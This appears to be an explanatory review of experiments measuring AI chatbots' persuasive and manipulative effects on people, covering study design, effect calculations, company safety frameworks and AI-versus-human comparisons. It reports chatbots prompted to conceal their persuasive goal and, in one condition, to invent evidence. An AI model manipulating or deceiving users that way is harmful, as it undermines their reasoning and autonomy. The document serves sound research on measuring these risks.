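# Measuring how far AI systems persuade and manipulate people in conversation, and whether the results apply to professionals

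## What persuasion experiments with AI measure

Experiments on AI persuasion measure how far a conversation with a chatbot changes what people believe and what they do. In a typical session, a participant reads about a public policy, say a rise in fuel tax, and rates her support for it at 40 on a scale from 0 to 100. She then discusses the tax with a chatbot that the researchers have instructed to argue for one side. They talk for at least five turns, each made up of one message from her and the chatbot's reply. Afterward, she rates her support again, this time at 52.

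Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind followed this sequence in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. They then asked participants to act on their final view, first by agreeing to something in principle and then by committing money. Finally, they debriefed participants and gave them a quiz to check that they had understood the debriefing.

The twelve-point difference between the two answers is hard to interpret on its own. The participant (called the persuadee in this field) may have changed her answer because the chatbot's arguments were good or because it frightened her. Or perhaps she had never thought about fuel tax before, and talking about it with anyone for ten minutes would have changed her answer.

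### Persuasion, manipulation and their neighbours

Persuasion is any attempt to change a person's beliefs or behaviour through communication. If a company sets up a chatbot to get savers to move their money into its fund, everything the chatbot writes for that purpose is persuasion, whatever its quality. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts and sound reasons and leaves the person room to weigh them. For example, the chatbot might show that the fund charges half the fees of the saver's current one and point to a document where the saver can check. Manipulation bypasses or weakens a person's reasoning. The chatbot would be manipulating a saver if it dwelt on poverty in old age until the saver was anxious enough to sign without comparing funds.

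Akbulut and colleagues treat deception as the kind of manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief. A chatbot that invents a government guarantee for the fund deceives the saver. Coercion differs from both because it forcibly removes options, as when the chatbot freezes the saver's account until the saver agrees.

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, contrasts persuasion with manipulation and uses "persuasion" only for giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, which is rational persuasion in the terms above. Anyone comparing two findings about "persuasion" has to check which sense the researchers meant.

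On a 0–100 scale, a saver who moves twenty points after reading about fees gets the same score as one who moves twenty points out of fear. Akbulut and colleagues therefore call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy" rather than "manipulative efficacy", since a shift may reflect both rational persuasion and manipulation. They separately measure how often the chatbot uses manipulative techniques, which they call "propensity". Propensity corresponds to the harm of the attempt itself, which wrongs a person even if it fails, because it disrespects their ability to decide. Efficacy corresponds to harm from the outcome, which occurs only if the manipulation works and the change runs against the person's interests. A saver whom the chatbot scares into a fund that then does well has suffered only the first harm.

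### Belief, choice and uplift

Belief change is how far a person moves on the 0-to-100 scale, and researchers report each step as one percentage point. Choice is what the person then does, such as signing a petition, paying for something or casting a vote. The size of a belief change doesn't determine whether the choice changes. Someone whose support for the fuel tax rises from 30 to 42 would still vote against it, but a smaller rise from 48 to 52 may change a person's vote.

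Uplift is the extra change that an AI system produces over some alternative, so an uplift figure can be interpreted only if the alternative is named. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, ran the largest public study so far with outside colleagues and published it in *Science*. According to Simon, more than 42,000 people in the UK discussed political issues with 19 language models, and their attitudes moved about 10 points on average relative to a control group. The conversations were also 41 to 52 percent more effective than single static messages, depending on the model. If a conversation moved people by about 10 points, a static message would have moved them by roughly 7, so the uplift is about 10 points over the control group but only about 3 over a static message.

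The same conversation can therefore have an effect of 10 points or 3, depending on the comparison. The 3-point figure is more relevant to a campaign manager who would otherwise send leaflets, and the 10-point figure to someone worried about chatbots reaching people whom no campaign would have contacted. Compared with a skilled human persuader, the uplift could be smaller still, or negative. Simon also cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model and $100 by traditional campaign methods, including the cost of reaching people. By that estimate, a chatbot no more persuasive than a canvasser would still have a cost advantage.

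Design choices in the comparison condition can be easy to miss. In the Google DeepMind experiments, people in the control group turned over information cards on a screen instead of talking to a chatbot, and the researchers had picked cards that favoured one option. Any effect in those experiments is therefore measured against slanted text, which is a harder test than a comparison with no information.

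### Why researchers assign people at random

A computer randomly assigns each participant to talk to the chatbot or not, so neither the participants nor the researchers choose who does. With enough people, the two groups are alike on average, even in ways nobody thought to measure. They have also seen the same week's news and answered the same opening question. Any difference between their final answers must therefore come from the conversation or from chance, and chance matters less as the groups grow. If researchers instead compared people who already discuss politics with chatbots and people who don't, the groups would probably differ in age, education and prior interest in politics, and those differences might explain any gap in their opinions.

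In a study by Google DeepMind (2026), researchers recorded participants' starting attitudes, then randomly assigned each person to one of three conditions. One was a baseline without AI. In the other two, a chatbot pursued a hidden goal, either with or without explicit instructions to use manipulative techniques.

These experiments measure the persuasive effect, which is the average difference in an outcome between the people assigned to the persuasive conversation and the people assigned to the comparison. An average of 10 points could mean that everyone moved by 10, that one person in five moved by 50 and the rest didn't move, or that most people moved towards the chatbot's side and a few moved away from it. An experiment also can't establish what a particular person would have answered without the conversation, because that person had the conversation. A participant who went from 40 to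 52 might have drifted to 45 anyway, so nobody can say how many of those 12 points the chatbot caused.

How useful the average effect is depends on the harm. For an opinion campaign aimed at millions, it is a reasonable first guide. In a hospital, the worry may be that one doctor in fifty follows a bad recommendation, which can easily happen even when the average effect is small.

### From written messages to conversations

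The experiments of 2023 and 2024 were often simpler. Participants read a message written by a language model and then gave their opinion. Much of the research interest was in tailoring messages to the reader. Matz and colleagues (2024), as summarised by Akbulut and colleagues, found that AI-written messages tailored to a reader's psychological profile were more persuasive than untailored ones.

Unlike a fixed message written by a model, a chatbot can respond when the reader objects, and by 2025 the largest studies had people talk with a model live. Besides the UK study, Simon describes an experiment in *Nature* in which researchers randomly assigned people to talk with an AI that supported one of the leading candidates in election campaigns in the US, Canada and Poland. The conversations changed candidate preferences more than traditional video advertisements did. More recent work compares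 chatbots with professional persuaders, and Simon reports a 2026 preprint in which chatbots were better than experienced campaigners at getting people to give money.

Other, cheaper tests need no participants. Some benchmarks score a model's replies for manipulative patterns, such as flattery or tricks to keep a user talking, and others have the model try to influence a simulated user. Akbulut and colleagues accept that benchmarks are useful for observing a model's behaviour, but they object that manipulation succeeds only when a person changes their view, and a simulated user is a guess about what a person would do.

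### Who wants the measurements

Google DeepMind wants these measurements for its safety policy, the *Frontier Safety Framework*, which names levels of capability at which a model could pose a risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind (2025) added a level for harmful manipulation in September 2025, and the current text, version 3.1 (Google DeepMind, 2026), dates from 17 April 2026. A model reaches this level if it would reliably and substantially change the views and behavior of people who talk with it in certain high-stakes settings, and if severe additional harm, compared with a world without generative AI, could reasonably be expected to follow. The company assesses each new frontier model against its capability levels before the first external release. The manipulation results it published with Gemini 3 Pro came from Akbulut and colleagues' method.

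Experiments provide evidence on the first half of that definition. Inferring severe harm from an average shift on a rating scale requires further assumptions about how many people a model would reach, what those people would do afterwards and who would be directing the model. Google DeepMind calls the level exploratory and says it may change substantially.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the Code's safety chapter requires providers to assess four risks in every case: the potential for harmful manipulation; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyber offence; and loss of control. The underlying rules took effect on 2 August 2025, with enforcement to start a year later, according to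 artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

There is still no agreement on what a developer must measure. The European Partnership for Democracy (2025) welcomed the reference to harmful manipulation but called the framing too vague to capture the risks to elections and civic participation. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that companies that signed the Code have since discussed, in a taskforce run by the Commission, how to identify manipulation scenarios. Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits certain manipulative practices only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm, and Akbulut and colleagues point out that no ethical experiment can inflict significant harm on its participants in order to measure it. Researchers therefore have to look for small, safe changes and draw conclusions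 from those.

OpenAI, by contrast, tracked persuasion as one of four categories of risk in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, but dropped it in version 2, *Preparedness Framework* (2025). To qualify for tracking, a risk must now be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (out of reach with older tools) and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Severe means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI stated that persuasion does not fit the criteria, without going through them one by one. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI explains that it relies instead on rules for how its models should behave, restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

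Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI seemed to be moving persuasion out of its core risks, perhaps to treat it as a broader matter for society and regulators. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found the company's reasoning for the change unconvincing. The measurability criterion partly supports OpenAI's decision, because researchers can measure a shift in attitudes quite well but have no test whose results closely track harm on the scale that OpenAI has in mind.

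European rules have since led OpenAI to address the subject again. On 28 May 2026, it published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal obligations (OpenAI, 2026). The framework lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks. For the other three, OpenAI estimates how severe and how probable the harm is and sets out tiers of capability. It does neither for manipulation, and argues that monitoring after release may suit the problem better than evaluations before it. Monitoring can detect an influence operation in progress, but without a comparison group it cannot show how many people changed their minds because of it.

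The Preparedness Framework still governed OpenAI's releases in the autumn of 2026. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* applied the framework to a new model and linked to the April 2025 update. In August, OpenAI had promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to develop the framework further, but the plans described there concern security, monitoring and alignment and do not mention persuasion.

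UK AISI exists to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of AI, and has no product to approve. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) lists the manipulation of human behaviour alongside cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons in the institute's work. One of UK AISI's research questions is how AI systems could influence people's views and reduce their autonomy. In a 2026 job advertisement, it describes a wide brief for its Human Influence team, including persuasion, manipulation, deception, advice-giving and the tendency to treat machines as human.

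### The people in the experiments

Nearly all of these bodies draw on the same kind of evidence, which comes mostly from people whom researchers recruit online and pay. Akbulut and colleagues, for example, recruited participants through crowd-working platforms. Participants recruited this way usually have no special knowledge of the topic and no duty to get the answer right. If they end the session with a worse opinion than they started with, the consequences are small, as research ethics require.

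Much of the concern about AI persuasion is about professionals, such as a doctor choosing a treatment while using a chatbot, an official ruling on a benefit claim, an officer reading an AI-written intelligence summary, or a manager approving a large payment. Knowing their field and having to justify their decisions to others should make them harder to persuade. But they often decide in a hurry, and they may have come to trust a system they have used for months, which could make them easier to persuade. Experiments on online samples cannot show which effects are stronger in professionals.

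Transfer is the question of whether an effect measured in one group and setting holds in another. It can't be assumed even among ordinary participants, since Akbulut and colleagues got different results across public policy, finance and health, and across the UK, the US and India. Research on professionals has mostly examined how they respond to advice from AI systems that weren't arguing for a position. Google DeepMind's threshold refers to high-stakes contexts, and its experiments covered subjects such as health and finance, but the participants were crowd workers, not doctors or fund managers.

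## How a conversation experiment is built and its effect calculated

Researchers have some freedom at each step of a persuasion experiment, and several of their choices change the final number.

### From recruitment to follow-up

The UK study in *Science*, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), had 76,977 participants across three experiments. It recruited them through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research. Everyone first had to write a few sentences about one thing they would change in the world, and GPT-4 screened out incoherent answers. A consent form told participants that they might talk with an AI model.

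Participants then rated a policy on three scales from 0 to 100. One policy was to reach net zero carbon emissions by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. The scales measured how far participants supported the policy, how far they thought it was a bad idea and how far they expected it to have good consequences. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues reversed the second answer, so that 70 for "bad idea" counts as 30, and averaged the three. Someone who answers 40, 70 and 50 scores 40. Reversing the question also reduces the effect of careless answers, because a person who drags every slider to 100 scores 67 rather than 100.

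Next, a computer randomly assigned each person to a conversation, a written message or a control group. It also randomly selected the model, one of eight persuasion strategies, and whether the model would be given any information about the person. Experiments with human persuaders need both people online at the same time. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) therefore opened their study for four hours at a time and matched participants as they arrived.

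The model works from a prompt that participants can't see. In the *Science* study, the instructions were to win the person over to the assigned position, to strengthen the agreement of people who already held it, and not to reveal this goal. One strategy relied on new facts and evidence, another on personal stories, and the simplest was just to be as persuasive as possible.

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues gave their model a more complicated task. In the American part of the study, it had to raise support for its own candidate and also make the other candidate's supporters less likely to vote. In the published peer review file, two referees, Alessandro Nai and Chiara Vargiu of the University of Amsterdam, objected that such a chatbot could send a mixed message by praising a candidate to someone it was also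 trying to discourage from voting. The authors accepted that the second instruction may have backfired and dropped it from their Canadian experiment.

Nai and Vargiu also asked whether it was surprising that the chatbots were polite and factual, since the prompt had told them to be. The researchers added a condition to the Polish experiment in which the chatbots got no advice on how to persuade. These chatbots used almost the same techniques, except that they told fewer stories, and there was no significant difference in persuasiveness. However, the estimate was imprecise and was consistent with a loss of 6 points or a gain of nearly 3.

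Participants in the *Science* study had to stay for two turns and could continue for up to ten. They earned their fixed fee after the second turn, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. A minimum ensures that everyone in the group is exposed to at least some persuasion, and a maximum keeps the conversations comparable. Lin and colleagues fixed the number of turns at three.

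Right after the conversation, participants answer the same rating questions again. In the *Science* study, they then saw their two scores side by side and explained the difference in their own words. In a debriefing, they learned that an AI had written the messages to persuade them.

Some researchers contact participants again later to see how much of the change remains. In the voter study, 1,936 of the 2,306 American participants returned, after an average of 41 days. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, in most cases five to ten months after the conversation.

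### Calculating the effect

Written as a formula, the persuasive effect is the gap between the two groups' mean second ratings, adjusted for any difference in where they started:

effect = (T₂ − C₂) − b × (T₁ − C₁)

T₁ and T₂ are the conversation (treatment) group's mean first and second ratings, and C₁ and C₂ are the control group's. The factor b is the average difference between the second ratings of two people in the same group whose first ratings differ by one point.

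Suppose six invented people rate a rise in fuel tax:

| Person | Group | First rating | Second rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | conversation | 30 | 46 |
| Ben | conversation | 40 | 52 |
| Cleo | conversation | 50 | 58 |
| Dev | control | 35 | 38 |
| Eva | control | 45 | 45 |
| Finn | control | 55 | 58 |

The conversation group ends at an average of 52 and the control group at 47, a difference of 5 points. But the conversation group started 5 points lower, at 40 against 45. In these data b is 0.8, so the lower start is expected to reduce the group's final average by 5 × 0.8 = 4 points. The adjusted effect is 5 + 4 = 9 pp.

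Six people are far too few for a reliable estimate. The 95 percent confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that would fit the data, runs from about 2 to 16 points. Without adjusting for the first ratings, it would run from −14 to 24, because most of the spread in the second ratings was there before anyone talked. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues make this adjustment for the same reason, using a regression that finds b and the effect in one step.

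To compare studies that use different scales, such as 0 to 100 and 1 to 7, researchers usually divide each effect by the standard deviation (SD) of the ratings. The six first ratings above have an SD of about 9.4, so the effect is 9 / 9.4, or 0.96 SD. This is very large because the six people gave unusually similar ratings. On a 0-to-100 question about trust in AI, the American voters had an SD of 28, which would make the same 9 pp effect only 0.32 SD. Specialists with similar training may also agree closely before the conversation, so an effect in SDs can look larger among them than among crowd workers even if both groups move by the same number of points.

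For outcomes with two values, such as signing a petition or not, researchers often report an odds ratio. The odds of signing are the number of people who sign divided by the number who don't. If 40 of 100 people sign after the conversation, the odds are 40/60, or 0.67. If 25 of 100 sign in the control group, the odds are 25/75, or 0.33. The odds ratio is the first group's odds divided by the control group's, 0.67 / 0.33 = 2.

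The share of signers rose from 25 to 40 percent, so people were 1.6 times as likely to sign, even though the odds ratio is 2. An odds ratio also doesn't show how common the behavior is, since a rise from 1 to 2 percent gives an odds ratio of about 2 as well. Readers need both percentages to judge how much changed.

### Choosing what to compare against

Suppose that everyone starts at 40 and that people who talk with the AI end at 52 on average. The uplift then depends on how other people end up without it:

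| Comparison condition | Mean second rating there | Uplift of the AI conversation |
|---|---|---|
| No conversation | 41 | 11 pp |
| Active control (chat on an unrelated topic) | 43 | 9 pp |
| Static text | 48 | 4 pp |
| Human persuader | 50 | 2 pp |

The 11 points are the AI's effect compared with doing nothing between the two ratings. Part of this effect may come from mood rather than the AI's arguments, because ten minutes of pleasant chat can make people more agreeable. An active control removes this part. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues had control participants talk with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral, non-political topic. Those participants had no reason to think about the policy, though, so the 9 points still include any change people would have made just by thinking about it.

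In the *Science* study, conversations moved people about 3 points more than static 200-word messages did. The messages moved people by 6.1 points when written by GPT-4o and by 6.9 when written by GPT-4.5. For the GPT-4.5 comparison, the researchers left out conversations in which a second model had picked the most persuasive replies, because the static messages had not been selected this way. In the 2026 study, a single AI reply averaged 294 words, more than the entire static message, so the advantage of conversation probably comes from the AI's chance both to respond to the reader and to write more.

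When an AI is compared with a human persuader, the uplift depends on who the human is and what rules they work under. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested crowd workers, champion debaters and professional canvassers, and offered cash prizes to the best of them. They all had to type each message live, without pasting in prepared text. The researchers acknowledge that this may have slowed the humans compared with real campaigns, where a canvasser can reuse a good answer. An uplift over humans in a text chat also doesn't show whether an AI would be more persuasive than a canvasser speaking to someone at their door.

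In their American experiment, Lin and colleagues instead compared two groups that each met a partisan chatbot. Half the participants talked with one that favored Kamala Harris and half with one that favored Donald Trump. The gap between the groups combines both chatbots' effects, so if each chatbot moves people 3 points its own way, the groups end up 6 points apart. Lin and colleagues therefore also report how far each group moved from its first rating to its second. This separates the two chatbots' effects, but without a neutral group it can't remove ordinary drift, such as the invented control group's 2-point rise without any persuasion.

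### What can distort the result

Random assignment makes the groups comparable at the start, but they stay comparable only if the same kinds of people finish in each group. If opponents of the fuel tax lose patience with the chatbot and quit, the remaining members of the conversation group will support the tax more on average, even if nobody has changed their mind. A referee of the voter study asked about such dropout. Of the 2,457 people who had completed the opening questions, 2,306 finished, and the study found no sign that the dropout rate depended on the assigned candidate. The researchers couldn't tell when people had left, because their software saved only complete conversations.

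In the other two studies, dropout was low but not always equal across groups. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues repeated their analysis with each missing second rating set equal to the person's first rating, as if the conversation had had no effect, and their main results held. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues calculated Lee bounds, which give a worst and a best case, and the AI still had an advantage over humans in the worst case. Suppose 95 of 100 people finish in the AI group and 90 of 100 in the human group. For the worst case, the analyst removes the five highest second ratings from the AI group and calculates the effect. For the best case, the analyst restores them, removes the five lowest and calculates the effect again.

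No such correction exists for people who never enter the study. Another referee argued that someone willing to spend several minutes with a chatbot may be more open to new arguments than the average voter. The authors agreed that their effects may be larger than a campaign would achieve. (In field studies, where many people ignore the chatbot they are offered, researchers can divide the effect by the share who actually used it.)

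Participants may also guess what the researcher wants and answer accordingly. Hiding the study's purpose makes guessing harder. Lin and colleagues told participants that the study was about how humans and AI interact and that the AI was neutral, although it was campaigning for a candidate. In the 2026 study, participants did not learn whether their partner was a human or a machine. Comparing two persuaders protects against this problem better than comparing a persuader with an unrelated chat, because participants in both groups can guess equally well which answer would please the researcher. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues add that politeness toward researchers should not last for months, whereas part of the AI's effect did. Politeness is therefore an unlikely explanation for the part that lasted, but it is harder to rule out for the larger part that had faded.

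Asking the same question twice causes a different problem. Some people reconsider simply because the question comes up again, but the control group also answers twice, which corrects for this. Others remember their first answer and stick to it to seem consistent, which reduces the measured effect in a way a control group can't correct. Researchers could skip the first rating for a random half of the participants and compare the halves, but the estimates would be less precise. Participants in the 2026 study could also return for several sessions, so the analysis includes the number of conversations each person had already had.

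A person who starts at 95 on a scale that ends at 100 can rise by only 5 points. In the voter study, for example, among Trump supporters who rated their likelihood of voting below 100, those who met the pro-Trump chatbot ended 4.0 points higher than those who met the pro-Harris one. Among supporters already at 100, the difference was 0.8 points, which must mean that those who met the pro-Trump chatbot fell less, since nobody could rise. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues reduced the problem in their first experiment by choosing policies with moderate public support. Lin and colleagues analyzed supporters and opponents separately. When a referee asked what it means if a committed voter moves from 100 to 98, they pointed to a separate question about how people would vote that day.

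Inattentive participants usually make an effect look smaller, because someone who isn't reading can't be persuaded by what is on the screen. To catch them, the *Science* study included a question about news habits that told readers to ignore the question and tick a particular answer. If researchers exclude people for failing a check given after the conversation, and the conversation affects who fails, the groups are no longer comparable. Researchers can avoid this by running the checks before random assignment.

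A chatbot would pass most of these checks. The writing task graded by GPT-4 screens out incoherent answers, but AI-written answers are coherent. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues disabled copying and pasting for everyone, mainly to keep human persuaders from borrowing arguments from an AI and spoiling the comparison. Participants could still retype a chatbot's answers, and software could still type its own. If such answers are common, the study partly measures how one AI responds to another.

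Human persuaders complicate the statistics as well. In the 2026 study, 19 canvassers held 975 conversations about policy, roughly 51 each. If one canvasser is unusually charming, all 51 of that person's conversations turn out better, so the 975 results are not independent. An analysis that treats them as independent produces a confidence interval that is too narrow. The researchers' regression therefore predicts each second rating from these terms:

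first rating + issue + group + number of earlier conversations + persuader + persuadee

The persuader term lets each persuader be somewhat better or worse than the group average, and the persuadee term does the same for participants who return. Similarly, a thousand conversations with one AI model are evidence about only one persuader. After a referee raised this about the voter study, the researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three models in Canada and one of two in Poland.

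The choice of issues can favor one side. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues let the champion debaters vote on which policy positions to argue, and used those positions for everyone. This favors the debaters, which makes any lead for the AI more convincing. But the debaters presumably chose positions that are easy to defend, so the effects may be larger than they would be for an average policy. The conversations in the *Science* study covered 707 positions, balanced between left and right.

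Lin and colleagues instead had each American voter discuss the issue or personal quality that mattered most to that voter. One referee objected that people hold their firmest opinions on such topics. The researchers had expected these topics to produce the largest effects, but conceded that they might have reduced the effects, because people may already have heard most of the arguments.

### Preregistration

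Researchers can analyze the data from one of these experiments in hundreds of ways, such as by issue, age, party or model. If they run 40 tests of effects that don't exist, about two will look significant at the usual 5 percent threshold. Preregistration limits the temptation to report only those two. Before collecting data, the researchers file a dated plan that states the main outcome, the rules for excluding people and the analysis. Readers can then distinguish planned tests from patterns the researchers noticed later.

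All three studies had such plans, but not everything in them was preregistered. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, for example, state that their follow-up survey was not. In the voter study, a referee counted more than 40 outcome models and asked for a correction. The authors first replied that they had only one or two planned main outcomes per experiment. They also said, correctly, that a correction would change the significance tests but not the effect sizes. In the next round of review, they added corrected values and labeled their unplanned analyses. One comparison, between strong supporters and strong opponents of legalizing psychedelics, was no longer statistically significant, so they deleted the sentence interpreting it.

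### The ethics of persuading people for research

Participants in these experiments hear one-sided arguments, some of them false. In one condition of the *Science* study, the researchers told a model that it could invent evidence if a lie would persuade better than the truth. Ethics bodies at Oxford, MIT and UK AISI approved the research. The usual justification for such conditions is that society needs to know what these systems can do, that each participant runs little risk, and that a debriefing undoes the deception. Researchers also assign people to both sides of political questions, which avoids pushing the whole sample in one direction.

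It is less certain how much a debriefing repairs. The debriefing in the *Science* study explained that the model's task had been to persuade, warned that such models can be inaccurate and invited participants to reflect on any change in their views. It didn't correct the false claims individually, so someone who had believed an invented statistic would have had to work out alone which one it was. Participants could withdraw their answers afterward, but this wouldn't undo any effect the conversation had on them.

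Lin and colleagues debriefed their participants before election day to avoid influencing real votes. As one referee noted, the researchers could therefore record only what people said they would do. Experiments on harmful positions are even more limited, since no researcher may let a chatbot talk patients out of their medication to see how many stop taking it.

The conversations are also sensitive, because anyone could use successful ones to train a more persuasive model. When a referee asked for the voter study's code and data, the researchers published the ratings, analysis code and prompts, but agreed with the editor to share the transcripts and chatbot software only on request. UK AISI doesn't let researchers share transcripts with outsiders at all, although Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues published 24 examples. Other scientists can therefore recalculate the effects from the ratings,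 but can't read most of what the chatbots wrote.

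## How far one conversation moves beliefs

A single conversation with one of the leading chatbots of early 2025 moved British participants' views on a policy by 9 to 12 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 models in the *Science* study. Among the unmodified models, the March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved views the most, by 11.8 points. Two of Meta's Llama models, which anyone can download and modify, averaged 7.3 points.

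### Candidates and advertisements

Views of famous politicians moved less, at least in the United States. In Lin and colleagues' experiment before the 2024 US presidential election, Trump supporters who talked with the pro-Harris chatbot moved about 4 points toward Harris. In Canada and Poland, voters who opposed the chatbot's candidate moved by about 10 points. Perhaps Americans already knew so much about Harris and Trump that a chatbot had little to add, but the three experiments also differed in their models and instructions, so the cause is uncertain.

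Tadepalli (2026) writes in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that these effects are several times larger than those of typical political ads. However, the ad figures came from older experiments with different participants. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) argue in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* that such a comparison may not hold, and tested chatbots and a campaign-style video side by side.

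In August 2025, a study recruited 12,988 Americans through Prolific. Some talked with a chatbot that argued for letting immigrants without legal status pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. Support for the policy was 20 percentage points higher in this group than in a group that watched an unrelated video. A 30-to-60-second video of a human advocate making the case raised support by 13.5 points.

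Other participants talked with a chatbot that argued against a $15 minimum wage, and opposition rose by 13.6 per 100. The matching video failed to load, so the researchers estimated its effect from an earlier experiment, reweighting that sample to resemble the new one. The estimated effect of the video was 5.9 per 100.

These larger numbers aren't directly comparable with those from the UK, because Chen and colleagues counted the share of people who expressed any support. A participant who went from "indifferent" to "slightly agree" counted as a full change, but might have moved only a few points on a 0–100 scale. The comparison is also between less than a minute of video and a conversation in which the chatbot typically wrote about 600 words. It helps a campaign judge what each format achieves per person reached, but it doesn't show that a chatbot makes a better case than a person given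 the same time.

### AI against skilled human persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues made that comparison more directly by having human persuaders and AI models argue for the same ten British policy positions between October 2025 and May 2026. The median conversation lasted six turns and 14 minutes. They instructed all the AI models to persuade with information, the approach that had worked best in the *Science* study.

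The human persuaders ranged from ordinary crowd workers to world debating champions. The table shows each group's effect compared with the active control, and the AI's lead over that group with its 95 percent confidence interval.

| Human persuaders | Number | Hourly pay | Preparation | Effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 132 | £12 | None | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp (6.7 to 9.7) |
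| Tournament winners | 87 | £24 | 4 days' notice, 13 conversations in the tournament | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 21 days' notice, 8 paid hours of research, 5 practice conversations | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | 7 days' notice | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp (4.3 to 7.5) |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | £30 | As before, plus 8 hours of coaching | 9.7 pp | 4.1 pp (2.5 to 5.7) |

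The crowd workers were a representative sample of the UK population, and the best tenth of them earned a £10 bonus. The researchers also held a tournament beforehand to find more talented persuaders. Over three weeks and four rounds, 1,154 crowd workers tried to persuade 2,634 others, and the most persuasive advanced to the next round. The researchers invited roughly the top tenth to the main experiment, where they were about 2.5 points more persuasive than the ordinary crowd workers. This difference can't be attributed to selection alone, because the tournament winners also had more practice, more notice and better pay.

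Every debater had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. Four were world champions, 11 had won continental titles, and they had competed for nearly nine years on average. Competitive debating trains people to produce a lot of evidence quickly, and the AI had been told to do the same.

The debaters and tournament winners had a strong financial reason to try. The four best in each group received prizes of £250 to £1,000. Each persuader also earned £15 per conversation if they were as persuasive as the AI, and proportionally less if they weren't. The debaters averaged about £8.50.

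The canvassers joined in the third of the paper's four studies. They came from a UK fundraising firm and had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers, but they scored slightly below the debaters. This doesn't show that debating is better training for persuasion than canvassing, because the canvassers had no paid research time, no practice on the platform and no say in the choice of issues.

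### What coaching changed

Debaters might improve once they have seen how the AI beats them, as board game players have. For the second study, 43 of the debaters came back for two four-hour coaching sessions. They could chat with the AI and read its instructions. They could also reread their own conversations, each marked with how far it had moved the other person, and see what the AI would have written at any point.

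After coaching, the debaters wrote messages that were 19 percent longer and made 54 percent more checkable claims per conversation. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so the coaching may not have made them more persuasive. They still had the largest effect of any human group. The AI was more persuasive than the coached debaters except when the researchers limited it to human typing speed and message length.

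The paper gives two figures for the AI's lead over the debaters before coaching, 4.6 and 6.0 pp. Both use the same debater conversations, which had an effect of 8.3 pp, but compare them with different sets of AI conversations. The 4.6 figure uses the AI's combined results from the first three studies, an effect of about 12.9 pp. The 6.0 figure uses only the AI conversations from the debaters' own study, where the effect was roughly 14.3 pp.

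The second method is the right one for judging the coaching, because it compares each group of debaters with AI conversations from the same study. The AI's 4.1 pp lead over coached debaters was calculated this way, so it should be compared with the 6.0 pp lead, not the 4.6 pp one. The gap therefore shrank by 1.9 pp. The debaters improved by only 1.0 pp, so the other 0.9 pp must come from the AI, which was slightly less persuasive in the second study. Only about half of the narrowing can be credited to coaching, even if the debaters' improvement was real.

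### Could an exceptional person beat the AI?

A group average could hide a few exceptional persuaders, so Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues estimated an effect for every human persuader in the first two studies, with separate estimates for debaters before and after coaching. The highest of the 318 estimates was 9.9 percentage points, 4 points below the AI's average of 13.9 in those studies.

Most people held only about 8 to 25 conversations, too few to measure any one person's persuasiveness precisely. The statistical model therefore pulls each person's estimate toward their group's average, which also makes outstanding individuals look more ordinary. Without this adjustment, three of the 318 estimates were significantly higher than the AI's. If all of these people had been exactly as persuasive as the AI, about 16 estimates would have been significantly higher by chance. These results don't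 rule out a rare person who is as persuasive as the AI, but they provide no evidence of one.

The researchers point out that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the human persuaders they tested. Those persuaders were also strangers to the people they talked with. A doctor who messages a patient, or a colleague whose judgment someone has relied on for years, starts with trust that these persuaders lacked.

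### Why an earlier review found no difference

In 2025, the combined evidence still suggested that AI and humans were about equally persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies, with 17,422 participants in total, that compared AI with human persuaders. The AI's average advantage was 0.02 SD, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. If answers on a 0–100 scale had an SD of 28, that advantage would be about half a point, and the upper end of the interval would be 2.6 points.

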